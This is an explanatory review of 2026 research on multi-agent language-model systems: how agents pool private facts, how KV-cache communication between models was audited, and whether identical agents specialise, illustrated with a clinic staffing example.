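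The benchmark has 30 tasks. Liu and colleagues ran them with three open models, six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files). That makes 54 configurations and 1,620 experiments. On average, 37% of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right answer, compared with 17% on GPT-OSS-120B and 8% on Qwen3-Next-80B.

The agents organised themselves well but still often got the answer wrong. When they had to find the largest number, almost all messages went to one agent, which is the efficient arrangement. When they needed running totals, most messages went to neighbours, and when they had to sort, nearly every agent wrote to all the others. The next table compares networks of GPT-OSS-120B with a single instance that had all the data. The amount of data grew with the number of agents.

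| Agents | Simple totals: one instance | Simple totals: network | Sorting and similar: one instance | Sorting and similar: network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but reason badly about what they receive. Their own logs support only part of that. The most common fault, in 37% of the runs they classified, was answering before collecting enough information. In one run, an agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 instead of 114. That is a failure to keep asking. Agents ended with conflicting answers in 30% of runs, and in 29% they had all the data and still calculated wrongly. (A run could have more than one fault.)

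Liu and colleagues also cite near misses as evidence that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it. On the simple totals, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partly correct answers but only 62% for fully correct ones. But an agent that never heard from one of the others could also end up close to the right total. The agents do have trouble combining information, though probably less than Liu and colleagues suggest.

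Shared files didn't solve the problem. With DeepSeek-V3.1, they gave the lowest success rate of the three methods, 32% compared with 40% for broadcasts. The other two models did slightly better with files than with broadcasts.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agents can agree on a wrong answer, and an operator who doesn't know the right one might take their agreement as a sign that they have found it. For example, a clinic normally needs 20 nurses on a shift, and four agents each know of a different event next week. The events require 4, 3, 2 and 1 extra nurses, so the agents' first estimates are 24, 23, 22 and 21. The right answer is 30. If the agents exchange only their estimates and each moves towards the middle, they will settle on 22 or 23, leaving the clinic at least seven nurses short.

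No compromise between the agents' first estimates could reach 30, because 30 lies outside their range. The agents need to add their facts together, which averaging the estimates can't do.

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested much newer models on staffing problems of this kind: three versions of GPT-5.6 and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5.5. Four agents each had one private fact, and the group's decision was the median of their final estimates. The agents sent each other estimates with explanations in some runs and only the numbers in others. Gao told the agents that each of them held a fact, but never asked them to agree.

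In a harder version with six agents, two described the same contract in different units, and one reported a new contract that another knew had been cancelled. To get the right answer, the agents had to count the duplicated contract once and leave out the cancelled one. Each row of the table covers 240 runs. "Accurate" means the group's decision was within one worker of the right answer for every role, and "agreed" means the agents' final estimates were within one worker of each other.

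| Task and messages | Accurate | Agreed | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up facts, with explanations | 221 | 223 | 220 |
| Add up facts, numbers only | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| Resolve duplicates, with explanations | 164 | 100 | 92 |
| Resolve duplicates, numbers only | 2 | 38 | 1 |

Agents that exchanged only numbers agreed on a wrong answer in 13 runs of the easier task and 37 of the harder one. More often they didn't agree at all. Sending a fixed sentence containing no facts along with the numbers didn't help, which suggests that explanations worked because of the information in them.

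But agents can also work out the facts from bare numbers. In the nurse example, an agent could subtract the usual 20 from each estimate, add up the differences and get 10. When Gao's agents had only numbers in the easier task, those running Opus 5.5 were both accurate and in agreement in 8 of 40 runs, and those running the other five models never were, even though they had received enough information.

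With explanations, five of the six models succeeded in at least 39 of 40 runs of the easier task, while Haiku succeeded in 21. These results are far better than HiddenBench's, but here the agents knew that each had a private fact, and no shared facts pointed to a wrong answer. On the harder task, Sonnet succeeded in all 40 runs and Opus in 38, but none of the other four models succeeded in more than five, so agents can fail to combine facts even after all of them have spoken. In 72 runs the median was right although the agents still disagreed, so an operator who accepted answers only when the agents agreed would have rejected correct ones. Gao requested low reasoning effort throughout, so these models might do better with more reasoning.

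Explanations also remained useful after the agent that wrote them had left. In another set of runs, one agent left the discussion without notice. The remaining agents still reached an accurate agreement in 41 of 48 runs if the departed agent had been giving explanations, and in 20 of 48 if it had sent only numbers.

### Training agents to tell, ask and use

Most models learn from examples and rewards that have little to do with sharing facts. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models specifically to share facts. Their method, CoSIR, uses a simple game in which each agent sees part of a table that rates four options on five qualities, and the team has to find the option with the highest total.

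Because the game is so simple, a program can calculate how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings an agent has seen or heard. It then measures how far the whole team is from the answer:

Φ = −Σ log₂ *P*ᵢ(correct option)

where *P*ᵢ is the probability for agent *i*, and the sum runs over all the agents. If an agent considers all four options equally likely, it adds 2 bits to Φ. If a message raises the correct option from 25% to 50% for two listeners, Φ falls by 2 bits and the sender earns a reward based on that fall. Repeating something everyone knows earns nothing, and the program penalises invented ratings.

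An agent earns a reward for asking a question based on how much a truthful answer would reduce Φ, whether or not anyone answers. It also earns rewards for choosing an option its evidence supports and for adding up the ratings correctly, so the training addresses each of the three failures separately.

| Model | HiddenBench before | HiddenBench after | Silo-Bench before | Silo-Bench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
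| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 39.0% |

The models had never seen these tasks in training, so what they learned in the game carried over to ordinary language. The training took about 15 hours per model. Rewarding only the team's final answer usually led to smaller gains, though it worked slightly better for Gemma on HiddenBench.

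One example shows why it helps to share data as well as results. Four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in 16 words divided among them. Before training, they exchanged counts without showing their words and agreed on 18, more than the total number of words. After training, one agent still miscounted its own words, but it listed them, and another agent noticed the mistake, so the team reached the correct answer of five.

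The changes in behaviour were modest. Qwen3-8B's agents mentioned 74% of their private facts on HiddenBench, up from 69%. Another model judged conversations from all three trained models. By its count, agents ignored what others had said in 23% of conversations, down from 26%, and went ahead without necessary clarification in 32%, down from 36%. But they withheld information no less often, and premature endings, the most common fault in Silo-Bench's logs, rose from 6.8% to 8.8%. Chen and colleagues didn't reward agents for recognising when the team had enough information, which may be why premature endings didn't become less common.

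### Controlling the discussion

Babu and colleagues' controller, Consilience, steers the discussion without changing the models. It tracks how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree, whether the latest message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. For instance, if the agents seem sure but have produced little evidence, it has the agent that disagrees most test the leading answer. If the discussion needs new facts, it calls on the agent that has spoken least.

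Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best version of the controller averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order. The option to bring in agents that had said little improved accuracy the most. When Babu and colleagues removed that option from the controllers, average accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the option to challenge the leading answer.

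Consilience also checks each move statistically. It scores every possible move by how much it improves the state of the discussion, and a move's regret is the gap between its score and the best available one. For example, if the operator has 19 earlier discussions and wants 90% reliability, the threshold is the 18th smallest regret from those discussions. If the new discussion resembles the old ones, the regret of the controller's proposed move has at least a 90% chance of staying within that threshold. If it exceeds the threshold, the system picks a better-scoring move.

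This guarantee applies only to one move at a time, and only to a score that Babu and colleagues designed, so a group can make nothing but approved moves and still reach a wrong answer. The check also added almost nothing to accuracy. The best controller scored 82% without it, averaged over the same 12 models.

Part of the remaining gain may come from the prompts, which tell each agent which facts only it can see and encourage it to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench's agents normally get no such hint, and Li and colleagues found that similar instructions doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks. Consilience's scores also can't be compared with those from Chen and colleagues' training, because results depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 64% on HiddenBench in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 15% with ordinary turn-taking in Babu and colleagues'.

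Much simpler controls can help too. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided the evidence for 300 questions between pairs of agents and made them label each message as a request, a piece of evidence or a final answer. All five models' overall scores rose by one to seven points, and the agents wrote 45% to 73% less.

### Which networks can rely on pooling

It seems models can be trained both to share facts and to use them, but the evidence here comes only from models with four to eight billion parameters, and the gains were much smaller than those from a good procedure. Builders would do better to start with the procedure, which doesn't require access to the weights. Training might matter more for teaching models when to stop asking, because no fixed number of rounds suits every problem, but CoSIR has not yet achieved this.

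On both HiddenBench and Silo-Bench, a single model with the whole context did better than models discussing freely. This supports using one model, but not conclusively, because steered discussions sometimes did better than the single model, and the single model in Silo-Bench became unreliable as the data grew.

Specialists can pool their facts well if someone knows what to request. Labelled requests suit the records and pharmacy agents because they answer predictable questions. But a list of requirements can't include a fact that nobody expects, and the hidden profile consists of such facts. A specialist network therefore needs a step in which each agent volunteers anything that might change the decision.

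Agents that each serve one person have the hardest task. The best remedy in Li and colleagues' experiment was to reveal everything, which the patients' agent is not allowed to do. Another of Chu and colleagues' tests shows that partial disclosure can work. Five agents had to schedule a meeting without publishing their full calendars. Agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 23% of the time in free conversation and 63% when they kept a record and moved in stages from rough times to specific proposals and a vote. But those agents all had the goal of arranging the meeting, and none held confidential information relevant to the choice.

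Copies of a model would avoid the hidden profile problem if they shared nearly everything they knew. But most of these experiments already used copies of one model, and being identical didn't make the agents tell each other what they knew. Copies could also pass on their internal states, so the sender wouldn't have to decide what to mention.

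## Do internal states carry more than text?

If the clinic's agent for patients sent all the internal states it had computed while processing the patient's messages, the date of her last painkiller would be somewhere in them. Several systems now send internal states this way, and most of their builders report higher accuracy than with text. But tests published in 2026 suggest that the receiving model often made little use of the states it received.

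### What a model stores as it reads

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value is what the token contributes to later computation. To process the current token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and gives more weight to those that match. Researchers call this attention. The weight of token *i* is

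*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *q* is the current query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*, and *d* is the length of each list. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the patients' agent is about to write the day of the last dose. If *q* · *k* / √*d* is 4 for the token "Saturday" and 1 for each of two other tokens, "Saturday" gets 91% of the weight, so the result is mostly its value.

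Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. The cache doesn't include queries, because the model needs each one only once.

To share the cache with another instance of the same model, the operator puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own in every layer, and the receiver compares its queries with both sets of keys. A different model usually can't use the sender's keys and values directly. Its own key and value vectors may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, its queries may not match the sender's keys.

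Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 36 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads, which are sets of attention that run in parallel, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. The cache for one token therefore contains

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers

or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A text token drawn from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most some 17 bits, so the cache has nearly 70,000 times the capacity.

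That ratio compares capacity, not useful content. A copy of the model that reads the same text will compute the same cache, apart from rounding, so sending it the cache of a sentence adds nothing it couldn't get from the sentence. Sending internal states can still save the receiver from having to process the text. If the sender is a different model, its internal states might also carry the results of knowledge that the receiver lacks.

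### Passing the cache to another model

The simplest method passes one model's cache to another unchanged, which requires the two models' caches to have the same shape. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. When the 4B model answered school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark using only the 8B model's cache, it got 83.5% right, compared with 87.0% using its own. When the 8B model used the 4B model's cache, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 39.2%. Two still smaller models did no better than guessing with each other's caches.

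Blending worked better. Khare took a weighted average of the two caches, number by number, and the 4B model then scored 91.7%, slightly more than the 8B model alone. That figure uses the weighting that did best on the benchmark, so it slightly overstates how well the method works. A one-sentence text hint from the 8B model raised the 4B model's score to 90.2%. When the smaller model helped the larger one, hints did better than blending on all four sets of questions. Blending was faster, though, because the 4B model didn't have to wait for a hint. It began its answer after 0.12 seconds instead of 1.47 and finished after 2.6 seconds instead of 3.9.

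Most pairs of models don't have matching caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate between them. Both models read the question, and the network uses their two caches to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the receiver's cache. The language models don't change. In tests pairing Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver with each of three senders, average accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than with the receiver alone, and 3 to 5 points higher than with text messages.

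One of Fu and colleagues' tests raises doubt about where the gain came from. The receiver averaged 41.5% across four sets of questions after ordinary fine-tuning with no sender, 46.4% when the network linked it to a second copy of itself, and 48.0% when the sender was a different model. They reasonably take the last increase as evidence that the other model contributed something, but three-quarters of the improvement had appeared without it. When they replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to about 21%, which is below chance.

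*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which needs no training and avoids translation by using copies of one model. A planner, a critic and a refiner work without writing any words. For up to 80 steps, the model feeds its final layer's output back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. The next agent receives the whole cache, including these wordless steps, and only the last agent writes an answer.

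When the agents shared internal states instead of writing to each other, their accuracy averaged 2.8 points higher over nine benchmarks and the system was four times faster. The advantage was 4.6 points when a summarising agent combined the work of several experts. Zou and colleagues also prove that the transfer is lossless, so the receiver's output is the same as if it had processed the sender's output directly. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, text would need up to 377 times as many steps as Qwen3-8B's wordless reasoning to express the same content. Neither the proof nor the calculation shows that the receiver needs that content. Every agent in these tests had the question, so the last one could have answered it alone.

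In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Qwen3-4B the cache of another, with parts of it erased. The full cache has 288 parts, one for each head in each layer. When the receiving copy could also see the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with only 10 parts, compared with 91.7% with all 288. When it couldn't see the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts.

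Chen and colleagues therefore built a translator, called dense latent communication, that is meant to preserve the whole cache. It has a separate small network for each head of the receiver. It is first trained to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer questions, sometimes when the receiver isn't given the question. They tested it on six pairings of Qwen3 models and six benchmarks. When only the sender was given the question, the translator did better than both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations. On GSM8K it scored between 82% and 91%, while text scored between 19% and 57%.

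The sender in that comparison composed the text message itself. It could have copied out the question without losing anything, and Chen and colleagues distinguish omissions in a generated message from the limits of text. In another test, they forwarded complete documents. Two agents each had one of the documents needed to answer a question, and a third agent had to answer it. With 8B senders and a 4B receiver, the answer was exactly correct 56% of the time with caches and 24% with text. But Chen and colleagues had trained the translator for this task, while the models that read text had no such training. When both models could see the question, text still did better than caches on a general-knowledge test and in most comparisons in medicine, neither of which the translator had been trained on.

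### Sending the wrong cache

All of these systems could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the message. Training a translator might teach the receiver how multiple-choice questions work, or an extra cache might make it more likely to answer in the right format. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested for this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver its own question with a cache that the sender had computed for a different one. The mismatched caches are as well formed as the matching ones, and the receiver gets the same set of caches across the experiment, only shuffled. Accuracy should fall if the receiver is using what the sender computed about the question it has to answer.

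In the first part of the audit, only the sender had the facts needed to answer. For each test, a program invented a new list of four nonsense names, each paired with a nonsense word, so neither model could have learned the list in training. The sender read the list. The receiver got one of the words and had to pick the matching name from four options.

Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which sends only selected layers. The receiver was always Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the results when the sender had read a list that didn't contain the answer.

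| Method | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache of a list without the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS got all 1,500 answers right, so a cache can carry private facts. The result also held when the facts were in short paragraphs instead of a list, and nearly as well with three other models. A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, got about 85% right. In the second column, the receiver scored 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it followed the wrong cache. In about 64% of cases, it gave the answer that would have been correct for the other example.

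KVComm delivered some of the facts. Cache-to-Cache delivered none that the test could detect, but this is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Fu and colleagues trained its translators on cases where both models read the same text. The audit also used just one released pair of models, which barely appears in their published results.

The second part of the audit tested only LatentMAS, using ordinary benchmark questions, which the receiver could see and often answer unaided. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs of 500 questions. MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams.

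| Model and questions | Right cache | Another question's cache | No cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | 64.2% |

It made almost no difference whether the receiver got the right cache. The only detectable advantage was 1.5 points, for the 4B model on GSM8K. The 4B model did better with no cache, by more than seven points on ARC-Challenge.

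On the medical questions, the right cache raised accuracy by 11 points over no cache, but the cache of an unrelated medical question raised it by 10.6. A higher benchmark score can therefore be mistaken for successful communication. Formatting explains part of the gain. Without a cache, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, compared with 34 when it had the right cache.

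Cheng and colleagues' experiment could have missed a small difference, so they also tested whether they could rule out a large one. They set the limit at 2.8 points, LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. For all the Qwen3 models, including a 14B version, the effect of sending the right cache was reliably smaller than that. They saw no advantage with Mistral-Nemo either, but its results varied too much to rule out an effect of that size.

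This shows that, on questions like these, LatentMAS's published gains needn't come from information about the problem passed between agents. It doesn't prove that the gains are false. The models were all small, and the harder programming tasks, where LatentMAS reported some of its largest gains, had too few questions for the audit's design. The audit also didn't test whether caches work better than text. The researchers did put the list of names into the receiver's prompt as text, to check that the task was solvable. Qwen3-8B again got everything right, and with the list in its prompt, even the wrong cache didn't affect its answers.

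### Sending a draft answer

A month later, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) reported similar problems in *Draft-KV* and proposed a remedy. On several benchmarks, they replaced messages in Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS with messages from other questions. This changed the score by no more than 0.6 points, even where the system added 15.4 points to the receiver's accuracy.

Their explanation is that the cache for a question is complete before the model writes its first word, so it can't include anything the model works out while answering. In Draft-KV, the sender first writes a draft answer, then sends only the draft's keys and values. The receiver reads them through a separate attention step with adjustable strength, which keeps them from mixing with its own cache.

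Training has three stages. The receiver first learns to read another model's states by reproducing a piece of text from that model's cache alone. It then learns to answer questions with the help of drafts, some of which are wrong. In the last stage, it trains on multiple-choice science questions, with a penalty if a mismatched message does much more harm than no message. Training changes only the connection between the two models, which has about a million parameters, 348 times fewer than Cache-to-Cache's.

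With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, as the receiver, the results on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux were as follows.

| What the receiver got | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.5% |
| Another question's draft, as internal states | 36.4% |
| The right draft, as text | 72.1% |
| The right draft, as internal states | 78.0% |

The content matters here. Getting the right message gave a benefit of 28 points when Wu and colleagues sent the states from the draft, but only 0.1 points when they used a smaller sender and sent the states from the question instead.

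It is less clear that the states carried more information than the text of the draft. Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on its own, so skipping the small model would have lowered the score by only three points. When the small model received the draft as text, it scored worse than the sender's own answer, which suggests that it sometimes misread a draft it had in full. The connection had been trained to use drafts, but the receiver had no training in using them as text, so a fairer test would train it on written drafts for just as long.

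Wu and colleagues also divided the evidence for a question at random between the two models, which is closer to the clinic's problem. Draft-KV beat text in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 6.4 points. But in seven of them, one model did better alone with its share of the evidence than the pair did together. The strongest pair, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, answered 45.1% of one set of questions correctly with Draft-KV and 41.7% with text, while the receiver alone answered 42.7% correctly. The receiver does use what Draft-KV sends, but the method isn't yet a dependable way to pool evidence.

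### Why text is hard to replace

A sender using text has to choose what to pass on, as Patel noted, whereas a complete cache of the conversation with the patient would contain everything else the patient had said. Text also takes up far less space. If the conversation were 10,000 tokens long, Qwen3-8B's cache of it would take up almost 1.5 gigabytes, while the text would fit in some tens of kilobytes.

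Text also works between models from different companies. Chen and colleagues' translator needs separate training for each pair of models and each direction, so connecting ten different models would take 90 translators. When the receiver couldn't see the question, their translator from a Mistral model to a Qwen model did worse than text on all three benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

When models send caches instead of text, people also lose a written record they can check. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns the wordless steps into text, but this helps only if the text describes those steps accurately. If an error or an attacker corrupts the states in transit, the receiver may act on them as readily as it did on the wrong caches in the audit.

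Internal states already have a practical use for copies under one operator. A records agent that has read a long patient file could pass its cache to another copy, so that the second copy doesn't have to read the file. The audit's perfect scores give some support to Patel's view that copies would hardly miscommunicate, at least for short lists of facts. They don't show that a receiver would notice an important fact it had no reason to look for. Hidden-profile tasks, in which agents hold private facts, would test that, because an agent that passes on its complete cache can't, in principle, leave out its private fact. None of these studies used such tasks.

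## Do identical models become lasting specialists?

The clinic's four agents differ because somebody gave them different passwords and different people to serve. If they had started out identical, they might have kept doing the same work or taken up different jobs. Identical agents reportedly did specialise in several experiments from 2026, but in some of these the rules push agents to differ, and in one the score doesn't distinguish specialists from generalists.

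### What makes two copies differ

Two instances of one model can differ in their permissions, the roles their prompts give them and the contents of their memory. An operator can also train them separately, which makes their weights differ, but then they are no longer quite the same model.

| Source of difference | Example from the clinic | What removes it | What may survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
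| Permissions | Only the pharmacy agent has the stock password | Cancelling the password, or giving it to every agent | Notes on stock it has already read |
| Role in the prompt | "You check doses for the pharmacy" | Deleting the line | Working habits it noted down while the line was there |
| Memory | Months of notes on which suppliers deliver late | Erasing the notes, or copying them to every agent | Conclusions other agents drew from them |
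| Weights | Extra training on pharmacy orders | Restoring the original weights | Whatever it wrote to memory after the training |

Memory is the most likely source of unplanned specialists because it builds up without anyone deciding that it should, whereas permissions and prompts last as long as the operator keeps them.

A simple test of which source matters is to swap one between two agents and see whether their roles swap too. Suppose the pharmacy agent answers 90% of stock questions correctly, and the clinic swaps the pharmacy agent's password with the records agent's and changes nothing else. If the records agent now gets 90% right, the pharmacy agent's speciality came only from its access. If the records agent gets 70%, and reaches 90% once it also has the pharmacy agent's notes, memory accounted for the other 20 points. If it stays at 70% even with the password, the notes and the prompt,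 the remaining difference must come from the weights. The clinic would have to repeat each test many times, because a model's answers vary by chance.

To see whether a speciality lasts, the clinic could remove whatever first caused it and let both agents keep working. An agent that still handles pharmacy questions well after its role line is removed has probably kept the speciality in its memory. If two agents swap job titles and neither changes what it does, the titles never had any effect.

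### Early wins

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, simulated eight identical learners that made forecasts in areas such as commodity prices, weather and air quality. The learners were simple statistical programs, not language models. In the cryptocurrency version, the market in each round was rising, falling, moving sideways or volatile. Each learner picked one of five forecasting methods, and only the learner with the best score learned from the round.

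For example, two learners might pick the same method in the first round, when the market is rising. One wins with a score of 0.97 against the other's 0.88, purely because of random noise. The winner gains some confidence in the method for rising markets, and its recorded preference for those markets goes from 25% to 33%. The loser does not change. Over 500 rounds, small leads like this can grow into lasting ones.

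Li measures the result with a specialisation index:

*S* = 1 − *H* / ln *R*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵣ ln *p*ᵣ

Here *R* is the number of conditions and *p*ᵣ is the share of a learner's preference that falls on condition *r*. The index is 0 for a learner with no preference and 1 for a learner with a single condition. One learner finished with 82% on rising markets and 6% on each of the other three conditions, so

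*H* = 0.163 + 3 × 0.169 = 0.669

*S* = 1 − 0.669 / 1.386 = 0.52

The paper's table gives 0.71 for this learner, but a worked example elsewhere in the paper gives 0.518 for the same shares. The table's final values for three other learners are also too high, at 0.58, 0.62 and 0.60, where the formula gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.43.

That table only illustrates the method. In the main trials, on six sets of real data, the index averaged 0.75. With four conditions, a learner would score 0.75 if about 92% of its preference were for one of them. But these learners received a bonus for good forecasts in their favourite condition. Without the bonus, the average was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that picked methods at random.

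Li concludes that competition causes specialisation and the bonus only speeds it up. Competition does seem to have some effect, but the rule that losers learn nothing itself strongly pushes learners to diverge. Without the bonus, a learner's preference doesn't affect what it does. It only records where the learner has won, so 0.33 measures how unevenly the wins fell.

The specialised group forecast 26.5% better than a group in which everyone used the single best method. A more useful comparison would be with one learner that switches methods when conditions change, but Li lists that comparison as missing. Each learner already keeps separate estimates for every condition, so one that learned from every round might do as well without the other seven.

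### Locked in, but perhaps not different

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 language-model agents, made up of two clans of six and six agents with no family. In each of 30 rounds, the agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, then each decided how to divide its labour. Their communities pooled the goods and shared them out according to preference. When all agents started with equal skills, a "lock-in" score averaged over five runs levelled off at 0.972 out of 1. It reached 0.985 when the groups had different skills.

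The score measures how closely each agent's preferences match its own skills, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that the agents have divided the labour. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 whenever the lists are in proportion. An agent that is equally good at producing all three goods and likes them equally therefore scores 1. A village of 18 such agents would also score 1, although none of them is a specialist.

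Ji and colleagues also removed the parts of the software that handled emotion, ethical judgement and social identity. Lock-in was 0.979 without them and 0.971 with them, and they accept that the stability comes largely from the language model itself. The score does not compare one villager's work with another's, so it cannot show that the villagers divided the work.

### Cleaners and eaters

A better test needs a task that agents fail if they all do the same thing. In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Eating apples earns a reward, but cleaning earns nothing directly. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) ran all seven agents on the same unchanged four-billion-parameter model and gave each agent its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. They trained all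 seven adapters on the same reward, the total number of apples the team ate, and did not prompt any agent to clean or eat.

The agents could still come to behave differently, because their adapters started with different random values and each adapter trained only on its own agent's decisions. An agent that happened to clean more in a successful game would become more likely to clean in the next one. Mao and Perrault report that the team divided into cleaners and eaters.

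| Set-up | Apples per game |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0 |
| Training, one adapter shared by all seven agents | 0.1 |
| Training, a private adapter for each agent | 93 |

The shared adapter occasionally reached about 55 apples in training, then lost the ability. Mao and Perrault think the updates for cleaning and for eating cancelled each other out, much as happened with averaging for the two clinics that needed first visits of different lengths. In another game, where all the agents needed the same restraint in picking apples, sharing an adapter only slightly reduced the number of apples, from 96 to 90.

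These comparisons come from one training run of each kind. Private adapters also averaged 93 apples over five runs with this model, but results varied far more from run to run with three other small models. The agents chose from a menu of ready-made actions, such as "clean dirt" and "eat apple", which made the task easier, and training made no progress without it.

A good team score doesn't prove that the agents shared the work, either. In a cooking game, the same training produced a successful team in which one of the two cooks did all the work. Apples grew, so some agents must have cleaned the river, but they may not have been the same ones each time. Swapping two agents' adapters would quickly test whether the cleaning role moves with the weights.

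### One model in every role

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) got agents with the same weights to divide their work. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run a small company. One instance is the chief executive, which plans the job and hires up to eight other instances as specialists. It writes each specialist a title and a job description, and can decide which tools each one gets. The specialists work through a message board and shared files. The reward is whatever the whole company earns, and training gives every agent equal credit for it.

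The chief executive changed which roles it hired over 200 training steps. The table shows the change in each role's share of all hires for software, in percentage points.

| Role | Training tasks | Tasks not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building | −25.8 | −7.7 |
| Leading | +11.5 | +4.8 |
| Checking | +13.5 | +5.1 |

The 25.8-point fall is in builders' share of the workforce, not in performance. Researchers' share fell similarly in science tasks, and on science tasks not used in training, the company hired more writers and checkers instead.

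Agents with different titles behaved differently. Lead engineers did twice as much hands-on production work as other specialists and spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Other specialists read a lead's work log 15 times as often as another colleague's. Early in training, 71% of opening plans gave each agent its own component to build. By the end, 36% did, and 49% had one main builder with others testing and reviewing.

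Since the weights are identical, these roles can only come from the agents' contexts and tools. If a lead and a tester swapped contexts and tools, they would also swap jobs, apart from random variation. The roles also end with the task. Only the model's skill at creating and filling roles lasts, and every instance has that skill in full.

Shared weights failed in Cleanup but worked here, most likely because the chief executive gives otherwise identical agents different job descriptions. The Cleanup agents had little to distinguish them beyond an agent number and a position on the map. The model here is also 30 times larger.

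Training adjusted a familiar kind of organisation, and some of the structure was there from the start. Zarov and colleagues built in the chief executive and penalised companies that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed. They also acknowledge that the roles may partly come from human habits in the text the model originally learned from, which presumably included plenty about lead engineers and code reviewers.

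It is less clear that the roles made the company more capable. With eight specialists, it beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. But on the benchmarks where the company did better, a single agent made to write as much achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight copies working separately, with a ninth choosing the best answer, came within a point of the company on average. The company did worse than a single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 41.6% against 48.3%. Its clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

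### The same blind spots

A new role changes what an agent focuses on, but not what the model learned in training. Suppose the clinic's model had learned that one day without the painkiller is enough, when the real rule is two days. All four agents would apply the wrong rule, and so would a fifth agent that the clinic added to check their work.

Shared training limits how much safety extra agents can provide. If three agents each make mistakes in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. But if a shared gap in their training causes mistakes in 8% of cases, all three are wrong in at least 8%, even if they have different roles.

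The eight separate copies give a rough idea of how much such errors overlap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a single agent scored 24.4%. If each attempt independently had that chance of answering any question correctly, at least one of eight attempts would be right 89% of the time. The eight copies together scored 27.4%. Either they mostly failed on the same questions, or the copy choosing among their answers couldn't recognise a correct one. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but another instance of the model would probably share either weakness.

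The overlap is far from complete. On a search benchmark, eight copies raised the score from 19.3% to 35.8%. Repeated attempts can catch random mistakes, and a fresh context can catch mistakes caused by a misleading history, as Cognition found with its code reviewers. Neither helps much if the model never learned the right rule.

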